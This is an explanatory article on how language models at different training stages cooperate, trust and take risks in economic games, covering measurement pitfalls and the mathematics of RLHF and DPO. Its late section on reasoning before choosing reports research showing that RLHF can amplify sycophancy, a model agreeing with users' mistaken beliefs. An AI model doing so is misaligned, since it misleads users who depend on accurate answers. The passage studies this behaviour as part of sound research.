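# How preference-tuned language models cooperate, invest and take risks in economic games

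## The games, the money choices and the stages of training

Economic games are short decision problems with fixed rules and money or points at stake. Economists designed them to measure how much people cooperate, trust strangers and tolerate risk. Researchers now give the same problems to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe the game in a written prompt, record the model's choice, and repeat this many times because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

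The choices vary widely between models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99 to 100% of the time in the first round of repeated cooperation games. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, offered 50 models a gamble with favourable odds. Some consistently staked all their money, and others staked nothing.

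Developers train a chat model in stages, first on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. A model could become cautious or cooperative at any of these stages, and a developer who wants to change that habit needs to know which one.

### Games with another player

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Affonso gave to models, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector 5. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Economists call a game a social dilemma when each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all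 cooperate. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which a player cooperates. For people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, it is about 37%, according to the meta-analyses Affonso cites.

When a game is repeated, even a selfish player can have a reason to cooperate, because defecting in one round may lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds. That reason disappears in a round that both players know is the last.

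The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player keeps a unit of money or puts it into a pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who put in nothing. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026, *COOPSHIFT*) gave models a version with three players and a multiplier of 2.2. If all three contribute, each ends with 2.2 units, compared with 1 if nobody does. But a player who holds back while the other two contribute ends with 2.47, the unit kept plus a third of 4.4. A player who contributes a unit gets back only 0.73 from it (2.2/3), and so loses 0.27 whatever the others do.

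Liu and colleagues also use several related games. In their donation game, a player pays to give a benefit to each of two others. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player pays, so each would rather someone else did. In the common-pool resource game, players decide how much to take from a shared resource that yields less per unit as the total taken rises. In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims an amount, and the lower claim earns a bonus while the higher one incurs a penalty, which rewards undercutting.

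The assurance game, or stag hunt, is closer to an investment. A player can take a sure payoff or join a project that succeeds only if enough others join. Suppose the sure payoff is 10 points, success pays 12 and failure pays 0. Joining is then the better bet only if the chance that enough others join exceeds 10/12, or 83%. Liu and colleagues vary the premium for success from 5% to 40% of the sure payoff, which lowers the required chance from 95% to 71%. Nobody can profit by exploiting the others, since joining pays best when the rest join, so the game is not strictly a social dilemma, although Liu and colleagues group it with the others. The risk in joining is that too few other players will join. *Averting Economic Collapse and the Solipsism Bias* describes a version in which an investor's payoff depends on both the partner's choice and a random draw.

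The trust game also makes the return on an investment depend on another player. In the standard form, a sender and a receiver start with $10 each. The sender passes any part of the $10, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) adapted this form for models. Suppose the sender passes $5 and the receiver returns 37% of the resulting $15, or $5.55. The sender ends with $10.55 and the receiver with $19.45. Because the money triples, the sender breaks even when the receiver returns one third of it.

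Those figures are close to the human averages that Affonso reports, where senders pass about half of their money and receivers return about 37% of the tripled sum. But the 55-cent profit is a poor guide to what senders should expect, because trusting a stranger in this game roughly breaks even. In the first such experiment, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, 30 of the 32 senders passed something. On average, senders passed $5.16 and lost about 50 cents, according to EconPort's summary, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that many later studies also found average losses.

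A purely selfish receiver would return nothing, so a sender who expects that should send nothing. This is the standard prediction for selfish players in a single round or a known number of rounds. Liu and colleagues use a variant with one investor and two receivers, who state at the same time whether they would repay an investment. The paper's cooperation rate weights all three players equally, so two thirds of it reflects the receivers' willingness to repay.

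### Gambles with no other player

To measure attitudes to chance alone, researchers remove the partner. The Gneezy-Potters task, named after the economists Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters, gives a player some money and asks how much of it to stake on a single gamble. In the prompt that Ouyang and colleagues wrote, the player has $10. The stake has a 67% chance of being lost and a 33% chance of winning "two and a half times the amount you bet". Each dollar staked is therefore worth, on average,

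0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 × 1 = +0.155 dollars.

A risk-neutral player, who cares only about the average result, stakes all $10 and expects to gain $1.55. A risk-averse player prefers a safer option to a riskier one of equal, or sometimes higher, average value, and so stakes less. The stronger the aversion, the smaller the stake. Economists often illustrate risk aversion with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of a player's money adds the same amount of utility. A player with logarithmic utility over the $10 alone chooses the stake x that maximises 0.33 × ln(10 + 2.5x) + 0.67 × ln(10 − x), which is about 62 cents.

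That result depends on counting only the $10 as the player's wealth. The best stake is 6.2% of wealth, so the same player with $162 in total would stake the full $10. A person's savings settle how much wealth to count, but a model has no savings, so its stake of 62 cents could reflect either mild risk aversion with very little wealth or strong risk aversion with more.

Eckel (2019), in *Measuring individual risk preferences*, points out that the task also cannot identify risk seekers, because a risk-neutral player already stakes everything. (She describes a version with 50% odds, which is more generous than the one given to models.) Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, can also lower the stake. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, calculated that a loss-averse player would refuse the gamble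 when judging one round by itself but would accept three rounds taken together. The models in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment face one round at a time.

Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman devised a different task, in which the player picks one of six gambles. Each pays its low or its high amount with equal probability, and Ouyang and colleagues gave models these six:

| Option | Low payoff | High payoff | Average |
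|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| B | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 44 | 32 |
| D | 16 | 52 | 34 |
| E | 12 | 60 | 36 |
| F | 2 | 70 | 36 |

The average payoff and the spread both rise from A to E, so choosing a safer option among these means giving up expected money. F has the same average as E but a wider spread, so a risk-neutral player is indifferent between the two, and only a risk seeker strictly prefers F. This lets the task identify risk seekers, whom the Gneezy-Potters task misses. The prompt gives each option's average and standard deviation (a measure of spread), so the model does not have to calculate them.

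Results from the two tasks are not interchangeable. A player with logarithmic utility over these payoffs would choose C, near the middle of the scale, but would look extremely cautious in the Gneezy-Potters task, staking only 6% of the endowment.

### Why a player might hold back

A low investment is hard to interpret. It can reflect risk aversion, which is a dislike of chance itself, or strategic caution, which is holding back because another player may not cooperate. It can also come from self-interest or a failure to understand the task.

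Risk aversion and strategic caution are hard to tell apart in the trust game, because sending money is a gamble on another person. Houser, Schunk and Winter (2006) tried to separate the two in *Trust Games Measure Trust*, a study of 117 students in Mannheim. Some played the trust game with another student. Others played with a computer, which they knew drew its repayments at random from the results of the 1995 experiment. Every student also made a series of choices between lotteries, which the researchers used to class them as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Against the computer, 90% of the risk-seeking students invested at least 4 of their 10 units, compared with about two thirds of the risk-averse. Against a human partner, only 58% of the risk-seeking students did so, and attitude to risk did not predict who invested.

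The groups were small, and a simple correlation found no link between risk attitude and investment in either version. The link appeared only after the students were sorted into three types. Still, the distribution of investments also suggests that students treated the two versions differently. Average investment hardly differed (5.17 units with a person, 4.42 with the computer), but students tended to send either nothing or everything to a human partner, while most sent the computer an amount in between. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and likewise found that the amount people send depends on whether the partner is simulated. So a model's refusal to invest in a trust game is weak evidence that it dislikes risk. A better test is to offer the same model a gamble with matching payoffs and no partner.

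A selfish player will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whatever they believe about their partner. In the assurance game, a selfish player will join if they are confident that the others will. Selfishness and generosity don't affect choices in the gambles, because only the player's own money is at stake.

The trust game is harder to interpret, because people may send money partly out of kindness. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, addressed this by comparing three games. In one, the receiver could not send anything back, so any transfer was a gift. Senders gave less in that game than in the ordinary trust game, where the amount sent seemed to reflect both generosity and trust. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the experiment online with people in the United States and got the same result for senders. A model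 that sends little may therefore expect a fair return but have no inclination to give.

Misunderstanding is probably the most neglected of the four reasons. Eckel warns that when people find a task confusing, their mistakes can bias the measured level of risk aversion as well as add noise. The Gneezy-Potters prompt could be misread in this way. In the original experiment, as Schwaiger and colleagues describe it, a winner gets the stake back plus two and a half times as much again. But a reader could take "win two and a half times the amount you bet" to mean a total payout of 2.5 times the stake, a profit of only 1.5 times the stake. On that reading, each dollar staked loses 17.5 cents on average and a risk-neutral player should stake nothing, so the answer that looks most risk-averse could come from a model with no aversion to risk.

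Several reasons can operate at once. Li and colleagues told o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, to maximise its profit as the sender in a ten-round trust game. The receiver was a simple program that returned a fixed share of the tripled money. In a transcript they print, the model predicted that a receiver out for profit would keep everything and concluded, "I should therefore send nothing and retain my full endowment". This decision combined the instruction to maximise profit with a pessimistic prediction about the partner. The model also described the game as "one-shot", although the researchers had given it the number of rounds remaining. When the program returned everything it received, this error left o1-mini with roughly $100 out of a possible $300.

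### How developers train a chat model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, using books, websites, code and other text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given an question, it may add more questions, as in an exam paper. Its training text includes stories about gamblers, economics textbooks, advice columns about saving and reports of the games described above, so it could learn patterns of cautious or generous choice from many sources.

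In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training the model on example prompts paired with good answers. People write many of these answers, and other models write many more. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text it imitates is now an assistant's reply. The resulting model answers questions, follows instructions and usually has a recognisable manner. If the example answers hedge, recommend prudence or praise working together, the model can learn to do the same, even if no example mentions a lottery.

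The next stage, preference optimisation, raises the probability of responses that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would favour. The chat model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training objective usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

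Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair, training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO usually uses a fixed set of pairs, and the model generates no new answers during training. A preference-tuned model is one trained with RLHF, DPO or a similar method, usually after SFT. Many developers add further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Post-training means all training after pretraining, and the base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of one model form a lineage.

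Researchers use the word "alignment" for more than one of these stages. Liu and colleagues call a model "Aligned" if it has gone through preference optimisation or another form of reinforcement learning after SFT. Ouyang and colleagues also use the term, but they aligned their models with SFT alone, and most of those models had already been through post-training. A finding that "alignment" makes a model cautious could therefore reflect training on example answers, on preference judgements or on both.

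### Three possible answers

Suppose a preference-tuned model stakes $2 of its $10 in the Gneezy-Potters task. Post-training may have created this caution, in which case the base model it was trained from should stake close to the full $10. It may instead have strengthened existing caution, if the base model stakes, say, $5, or weakened it, if the base model stakes 50 cents. The SFT version helps identify which stage of training caused the change. If it already stakes $2, the example answers are the more likely source, and preference optimisation has added little.

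The same three answers are possible for cooperation, but the answer may not be the same as for risk. Training could make a model more likely to share with a partner and less likely to bet on a coin. The answer may also differ between lineages, since developers use different examples and judges.

The comparison is meaningful only if the base model is not choosing at random. If it picked whole-dollar stakes from $0 to $10 at random, it would stake $5 on average and look like a moderately cautious investor.

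## How a language model is made to choose, and what can distort its answers

### From prompt to data point

The prisoner's dilemma in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) shows how researchers get a single data point. One of the players is Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The prompt opens with "You are a rational agent playing a strategic game for real payoffs" and an instruction to maximise the model's own total. It then names the game, lists the actions (Cooperate and Defect) and gives the payoffs in a small grid, with the model's own points first. The moves from earlier rounds follow, and the prompt ends with a request for exactly one word.

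A second copy of the model gets the same prompt from the other player's side. The software adds both answers to the history and prompts both copies again, for 50 rounds. The researchers ran the game ten times and averaged the results. Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round of all ten games.

When the last line of the prompt was changed to ask the model to think step by step before answering, the model defected in nearly every round. Neither this result nor the one from immediate answers gives the model's "true" cooperation rate, since answering immediately and answering after reasoning are different tasks.

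The sampling method also affects how often a model appears to cooperate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the more likely ones. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so a slight preference looks like a fixed rule. On 100 prisoner's dilemma prompts, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave Defect an average probability of 61% (counting only the two action words), and Defect was the more likely word every time. Temperature zero would therefore produce a cooperation rate of 0% on those prompts, even though the model's average probability of cooperating was 39%.

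Less extreme sampling settings can also exaggerate a model's preference. Liu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7, which sharpens the probabilities, and kept only the most likely tokens that together reach 80%. Suppose a model gives one label a 73% probability and the other 27%. The temperature changes these to about 81% and 19%, the cut-off removes the second label, and the model picks the first every time. Some variation survives because their models wrote a rationale before choosing, and rationales differ from run to run. Still, a recorded rate of 100% doesn't necessarily mean the model was nearly certain.

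Researchers can avoid sampling altogether by reading the probabilities of the action words. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this to predict human players' decisions, but the calculation also works for a model's own choices. They divide the probability of one action word by the total for all the action words:

P(cooperate) = p("cooperate") / [p("cooperate") + p("defect")].

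This method takes one pass through the model and gives the same number every time, but it requires access to the probabilities. It also captures only the immediate answer, which is a serious limitation for a model like Llama-3-70B, whose choice reverses after reasoning.

### Why base models are hard to test fairly

A base model has not been trained to answer questions, so it may follow "What do you choose?" with a comment on game theory or the other player's move. Base and chat models may therefore give different results because they differ in how well they follow instructions, even if they are equally willing to cooperate.

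Shapira and colleagues dealt with this by ending each prompt with an unfinished data field, made up of the label "decision" and an open quotation mark. Even a base model would naturally continue this with an action word. When they replaced the field with a looser ending, the probability that base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

The division in the formula hides this failure. If a model assigns a probability of 4% to "cooperate" and 2% to "defect", the formula returns a cooperation rate of 67%, although 94% of the probability went to other responses. Shapira and colleagues therefore dropped a pair of models from a family of games if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, on average. A second filter removed pairs in which neither model predicted people's choices even moderately well. The two filters left 235 of the 480 possible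 comparisons (120 pairs in each of four families of games). The filtering is sensible, but it means the results describe base models that handle the format well.

A valid answer may still be uninformative. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, the base version of Mistral-7B contributed 48 to 49% of the time, whether each unit contributed returned 0.8 or only 0.4 to the contributor. The model may be indifferent between the two actions, or its answers may be noise because it has not connected the payoffs to the labels. Its choices are not evenly split in every game. In the assurance game it joined the project 72 to 75% of the time, though that rate also hardly changed with the payoffs.

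A base rate near 100% is also hard to interpret. The base version of SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, cooperated at least 99% of the time in five games. But in the traveler's dilemma, where low claims undercut the other player, it claimed close to the minimum. Generosity doesn't explain the low claims, but a habit of picking the first option would explain both results if the prompts listed cooperation and the lowest claim first.

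A useful check is to change the payoffs and see whether the model's choices change too. Some base models pass. The base version of OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI, volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering cost little and 30% when it cost nearly as much as it brought in.

### Partners, past rounds and endings

A one-shot game shows how a model acts with no history of play. Repeated play shows how it responds to others, but the result depends on who the others are. Many experiments use self-play, in which copies of one model play each other. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also paired different models. Three larger models that always cooperated with their own copies ended up in almost complete mutual defection when paired with Llama-3-8B, which defects nearly every round. A cooperation rate measured in self-play can therefore be a poor guide to how a model treats other players.

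This complicates comparisons between stages of training. If Liu and colleagues replace an SFT model with its preference-tuned successor in self-play, they replace its partners too, and a small difference in how readily the models forgive can grow over 200 rounds. A fixed partner, such as the simple program Li and colleagues used in their trust game, removes part of the problem, but the histories of play can still diverge because the program may respond to what the model does.

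A stricter method is to give every model the same history. Liu and colleagues wrote seven scripted histories, including one in which everybody cooperates and one in which only the partners do, and asked each model for a single decision in round 41. Any difference between the models' decisions then comes from how they respond to the same history. But a model may face a history that its own play would never have produced.

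Answers can also depend on what the prompt says about future rounds, since a known last round removes the selfish reason to cooperate. Liu and colleagues compared a prompt that announced a final round with one that gave a 99% chance of another. The second prompt also made long-run points the goal and said that later players would see the current action, so its effect can't be attributed to the chance of another round alone. Averaged over all stages of training, the second prompt raised restraint in the common-pool resource game by about 15 percentage points and left public goods contributions almost unchanged.

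### Wording, order and familiar games

In an experiment by Oh and Demberg, described by Lin (2025) in *From Prompts to Constructs*, switching option labels between "Case 1" and "(A)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. People can usually ignore such labels. The order of the options can also matter. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a coordination game in which both players want to choose the same event, but one prefers the opera and the other football. In 11 of 12 pairings, the models settled mostly on the opera. They may have deferred to the first player, who prefers the opera, or favored whichever option came first in the prompt.

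The usual remedy for order bias is to run the game with the options in both orders and average the results. This removes the bias from the average, but a model that always picks the first option then looks the same as one that cooperates exactly half the time. Reporting the results for each order separately distinguishes the two.

When a game is famous, a model can repeat a familiar answer from its training text without working through the payoffs. Llama-3-8B cooperated in 2% of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers presented the same payoffs as an unnamed "decision task", it cooperated in 51% of rounds on average, with large differences between runs. The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" also strongly affect choices on their own. New payoffs and neutral labels make recall less likely, but they can make the task harder to understand.

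Even changing a number may alter more than the experimenter intends. Lin cites work by Gui and Toubia in which a model was told that a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model responded as if competitors' prices had changed too, and at first it became more willing to buy as the price rose. Raising the multiplier in a public goods game might likewise change the kind of situation the model infers, as well as improving the return.

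The money is hypothetical in all of these experiments, even if the prompt refers to "real payoffs". An early version of *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang et al., 2024) offered models $10 to stake on an asset with equal chances of doubling or losing the investment, then repeated the question with $100 and $500. The models' stated attitudes to risk predicted their stakes at all three scales. This is evidence of consistency, but a model that treated the question as a request for prudent financial advice could be just as consistent. The stakes are also hard to interpret. The bet neither gains nor loses money on average, so a risk-averse player should stake nothing and a risk-neutral player has no reason to prefer one amount over another.

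Chat models sometimes decline to choose. Lin mentions a test in which GPT-4 could say which of two mental states was more likely but would not commit when asked directly. If a model is given 100 choices between a gamble and a safe option, and it takes the gamble 30 times, takes the safe option 30 times and refuses to choose 40 times, its rate of risk-taking is 50% if the researcher drops the refusals and 30% if the researcher counts them as caution. Since post-training can increase refusals, a study should report them separately.

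### How many observations are there?

A researcher can collect thousands of answers in an afternoon, but how many independent observations they provide depends on the claim. Five hundred separate answers from one model to one prompt measure its cooperation rate on that prompt well, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points at most, but they count as only one case for a claim about chat models in general. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), Lin's practical companion to the review, advises researchers to base sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions or model runs.

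The design-effect formula shows how much difference this makes. If n answers come in groups of m from each model, and two answers from the same model have correlation r, the effective number of independent observations is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With yes-or-no choices, r is roughly the share of the variation that comes from differences between models. It would be about 0.5 if half the models cooperated 15% of the time and the other half 85%. Five models with 500 trials each give 2,500 answers, but with r = 0.5 the effective number is

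2,500 / (1 + 499 × 0.5) = 2,500 / 250.5 ≈ 10.

A margin of error calculated from all 2,500 answers would be about 16 times too narrow. Running more trials on the same five models barely helps, because 20 trials per model already give the equivalent of 9.5 independent observations, and the maximum is 10. Adding models helps more, since ten models with 20 trials each give the equivalent of 19.

The same formula appears in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which examined models that rated the same item ten times. Treating the ratings as independent understated the standard error by a median factor of 2.7, so ten ratings carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

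Rounds of a repeated game are not independent, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat each whole run as one observation. That suits claims about a particular model. Liu and colleagues want to generalise across models, so they reduce each lineage to one estimate, for a total of seven. Testing many payoff settings doesn't make up for having so few lineages, because about 90% of the variation in the gap between SFT and base models in the public goods game lay between lineages, and only 10% between payoff settings.

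Even seven lineages may be fewer than seven independent cases. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that language models are not independent of one another. Developers train on overlapping text, and some start from another developer's base model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend mixed models, a form of regression that estimates several sources of variation at once. In a game experiment, these could include the language model, the wording and the payoffs. The method makes better use of the data, but it cannot make up for untested lineages.

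### Which comparison isolates which cause

A survey of chat models can show that many are cautious, but not where the caution comes from, because the models differ in pretraining text, size, example answers and preference data all at once.

Comparing a base model with its own chat version holds pretraining fixed. Shapira and colleagues write that such pairs isolate the effect of alignment, but they use "alignment" to mean everything after pretraining, usually SFT and preference optimisation together. The two stages may have opposite effects. If SFT lowers cooperation by 10 percentage points and preference optimisation raises it by 8, the comparison shows a drop of only 2 points, and post-training appears to have had almost no effect.

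The SFT model must also have been trained from the pretrained model it is compared with. InternLM2 has two pretrained releases, one of which went through additional pretraining. Liu and colleagues used the other, because the developers had trained the SFT version from it. Otherwise, the effect of the additional pretraining would have been mistaken for an effect of SFT.

Including the SFT model in the comparison only partly separates the effects of the two stages, because the difference between the base and SFT models also includes any gain in the ability to answer at all. Comparing the SFT and preference-tuned models isolates the effect of the second stage better, since both can follow instructions and use the same chat format. The difference between them is the best available estimate of what the preference stage adds, provided the last stage used preferences. In DeepSeekMath, one of Liu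 and colleagues' seven lineages, the last stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics.

A small gap at that last step, however, wouldn't rule out the influence of human preferences. If a preference-tuned model wrote the example answers, the new model could have picked up its habits during SFT. To find out which preferences caused a large gap, researchers have to train copies of the same SFT model on different judgements and give them the same games.

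## What the mathematics of preference optimisation predicts about choices

Unlike the other stages of training, preference optimisation has a short formula for the model that perfect training would produce. The formula gives the new probability of every answer, based on the starting model, the rewards and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It applies to any behaviour, including cooperating and staking money on a gamble.

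### The best model under a penalty

The penalty in RLHF is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the starting model. For each answer the new model gives, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old probability, then average over answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. For a given prompt, training maximises the average, over the new model's answers y, of

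r(y) − b × ln[p_new(y) / p_old(y)],

where r(y) is the reward and b is the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a derivation of the optimum that takes only a few lines. Dividing everything by b doesn't change which model is best, and it lets the two terms combine into one:

−ln[p_new(y) / (p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/b))].

The product p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/b) is not yet a probability, because it need not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing by its total, Z, fixes that and defines a new model:

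p*(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z.

The quantity to maximise can be written as ln Z minus the KL divergence between the new model and p*. Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the starting model and the rewards. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the new model is identical to p*, so p* is the optimum.

Z cancels when we compare two answers. If the only options are to cooperate (C) and to defect (D), then

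new odds of cooperating = old odds × exp[(r_C − r_D) / b].

The log-odds of cooperating, ln[p/(1 − p)], shift by the reward difference divided by b. Doubling both the rewards and b leaves the optimum unchanged, so a value such as b = 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### From a mild majority to near-uniform play

Suppose a model cooperates 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and the cooperative answer earns 1 more unit of reward than the alternative.

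| Penalty strength b | Odds multiplied by | Cooperation at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.997% |

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). A reward difference of 1 therefore means that only 73% of raters prefer the cooperative answer. If 55% prefer it, the reward difference is 0.2, but with a weak penalty (b = 0.1) this also lifts cooperation from 60% to 92%.

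The same thing can happen to stakes in a gamble. Say an SFT model stakes $2, $5 or $10 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and raters slightly favour the middle answer, giving it half a unit more reward than the others. At b = 0.1, the optimal model stakes $5 in 99% of its answers. The average stake falls only from $5.60 to about $5.00, but nearly all the variety is gone, so an experiment that reported only averages would miss most of the effect.

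GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this kind of narrowing comes from the objective, whichever algorithm optimises it. Differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so in their example, with a penalty strength of 0.001, the optimum is effectively a single answer. They tested this by changing the objective to give more reward to good answers that the starting model rarely gave. The trained models became more varied with no loss of quality, which is decent evidence that the original objective caused the narrowing.

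*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the narrowing is never total, because the optimum keeps some probability on every answer the starting model could give. This hardly matters to an experimenter, since the model in the last row of the table defects only about once in 33,000 decisions.

### How DPO reaches the same optimum

DPO runs the formula backwards. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

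r(y) = b × ln[p*(y) / p_old(y)] + b × ln Z.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the Z term drops out, and the model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. For each pair, with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, DPO minimises

−ln σ( b × ln[p_new(w)/p_old(w)] − b × ln[p_new(l)/p_old(l)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. If 73% of raters prefer the cooperative answer, the loss is lowest when b times the change in log-odds equals 1. At b = 0.5 this again takes cooperation from 60% to 92%.

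However, actual datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, so the preference looks unanimous and the loss keeps falling as the log-odds grow without limit. The length of training and the influence of other pairs then stop the log-odds from growing indefinitely, but the formula describes neither.

### Preference collapse and the starting model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" to describe cases where a tuned model virtually ignores minority preferences. They point out that without any penalty, the model always chooses the preferred answer even if only 51% of people prefer it. With a penalty of b = 0.1 and an evenly split starting model, an answer preferred by 70% of people is chosen more than 99% of the time.

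Their main argument, though, is that the result depends on the starting model. Suppose it defects 99% of the time, while 73% of raters prefer cooperation. At b = 1 the optimal model cooperates in only 2.7% of decisions, so the raters' majority has almost no visible effect. At b = 0.1 the same majority produces 99.6% cooperation. Near-uniform behaviour can therefore result from rewards that strongly changed the model or from a starting model that was already one-sided, and we cannot tell which from the final cooperation rate alone.

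Xiao and colleagues attribute collapse to the penalty, because it carries over the starting model's bias, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to reward maximisation and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. In the formula, rewards concentrate the probabilities and the penalty preserves the starting model's bias. If two answers earn equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model, however small b is.

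Preference optimisation can also make a model's choices more varied. If the rewards favour defection by 0.2 and b is 0.5, a model that cooperated 60% of the time before tuning will cooperate 50% of the time afterwards.

When Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to the same prompt, the starting models usually gave one of them nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect this is partly because of length, since a long answer is less probable than a short one. That makes the finding hard to apply to games, where a model can reach the same action through thousands of different texts.

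### When the model reasons before choosing

Many experiments let the model write a rationale before choosing. The reward then depends on the whole text, so two answers that both end in "cooperate" can score very differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a theorem that covers such cases. The paper studies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem applies to any behaviour. In a game, it implies that preference tuning multiplies the odds of cooperating by the average of exp(r/b) over the starting model's cooperative answers, divided by the same average over its defecting answers.

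Because these are averages of exponentials, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate them. Suppose every cooperative answer earns a reward of 1, while 95% of defecting answers earn 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually well argued, earn 3. Cooperative answers score much better on average (1 against 0.15). Cooperation rises from 60% to 68% at b = 1, but it falls to 34% at b = 0.5, because the few excellent arguments for defection outweigh everything else. Raters who care only about the quality of an argument could therefore change how a model plays.

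When the penalty is strong, the change in the cooperation rate is roughly p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward, divided by b, where p is the starting rate. A reward difference that adds 2.5 percentage points when the starting rate is 50% adds only 0.1 of a point when it is 99%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also tested whether reward gaps predict the direction of change. They took questions in which the user stated a mistaken belief. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then drew several answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Choosing the best of several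 answers is only a stand-in for training, but the same method would suit games. A researcher could score cooperative and defecting answers before tuning and predict which way tuning will move the model.

### What the formula leaves open

The formula doesn't determine whether tuning makes a model more or less cooperative. Raters who like warm answers might make it more cooperative, while those who like expert-sounding answers might reward the textbook case for defection. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart suggest that tuning narrows models towards socially approved choices, which they offer as a reason why aligned models are worse at predicting people's decisions in repeated games. This explanation assumes that tuning rewards socially approved choices, which doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

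A bigger gap is that raters seldom judge moves in games. Rafailov and colleagues used preferences over summaries and dialogue, and Xiao and colleagues used a public dataset of rated conversations. The derivation covers one prompt at a time, so the objective doesn't directly constrain the model's answers to prompts that never appear in training. Any effect on a prisoner's dilemma must therefore come from generalisation. For example, a preference for careful medical advice might carry over to lotteries, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

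The starting model is normally the SFT model, so the 60% in the example is the cooperation rate after SFT. The formula does not explain how SFT produced that rate. SFT has a different objective, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as encouraging a model to cover all the main kinds of answer in its examples. If 60% of the example answers to a game cooperate, an ideal SFT model cooperates 60% of the time. SFT can still produce one-sided play, probably because the examples are one-sided or because of how the model generalises from them.

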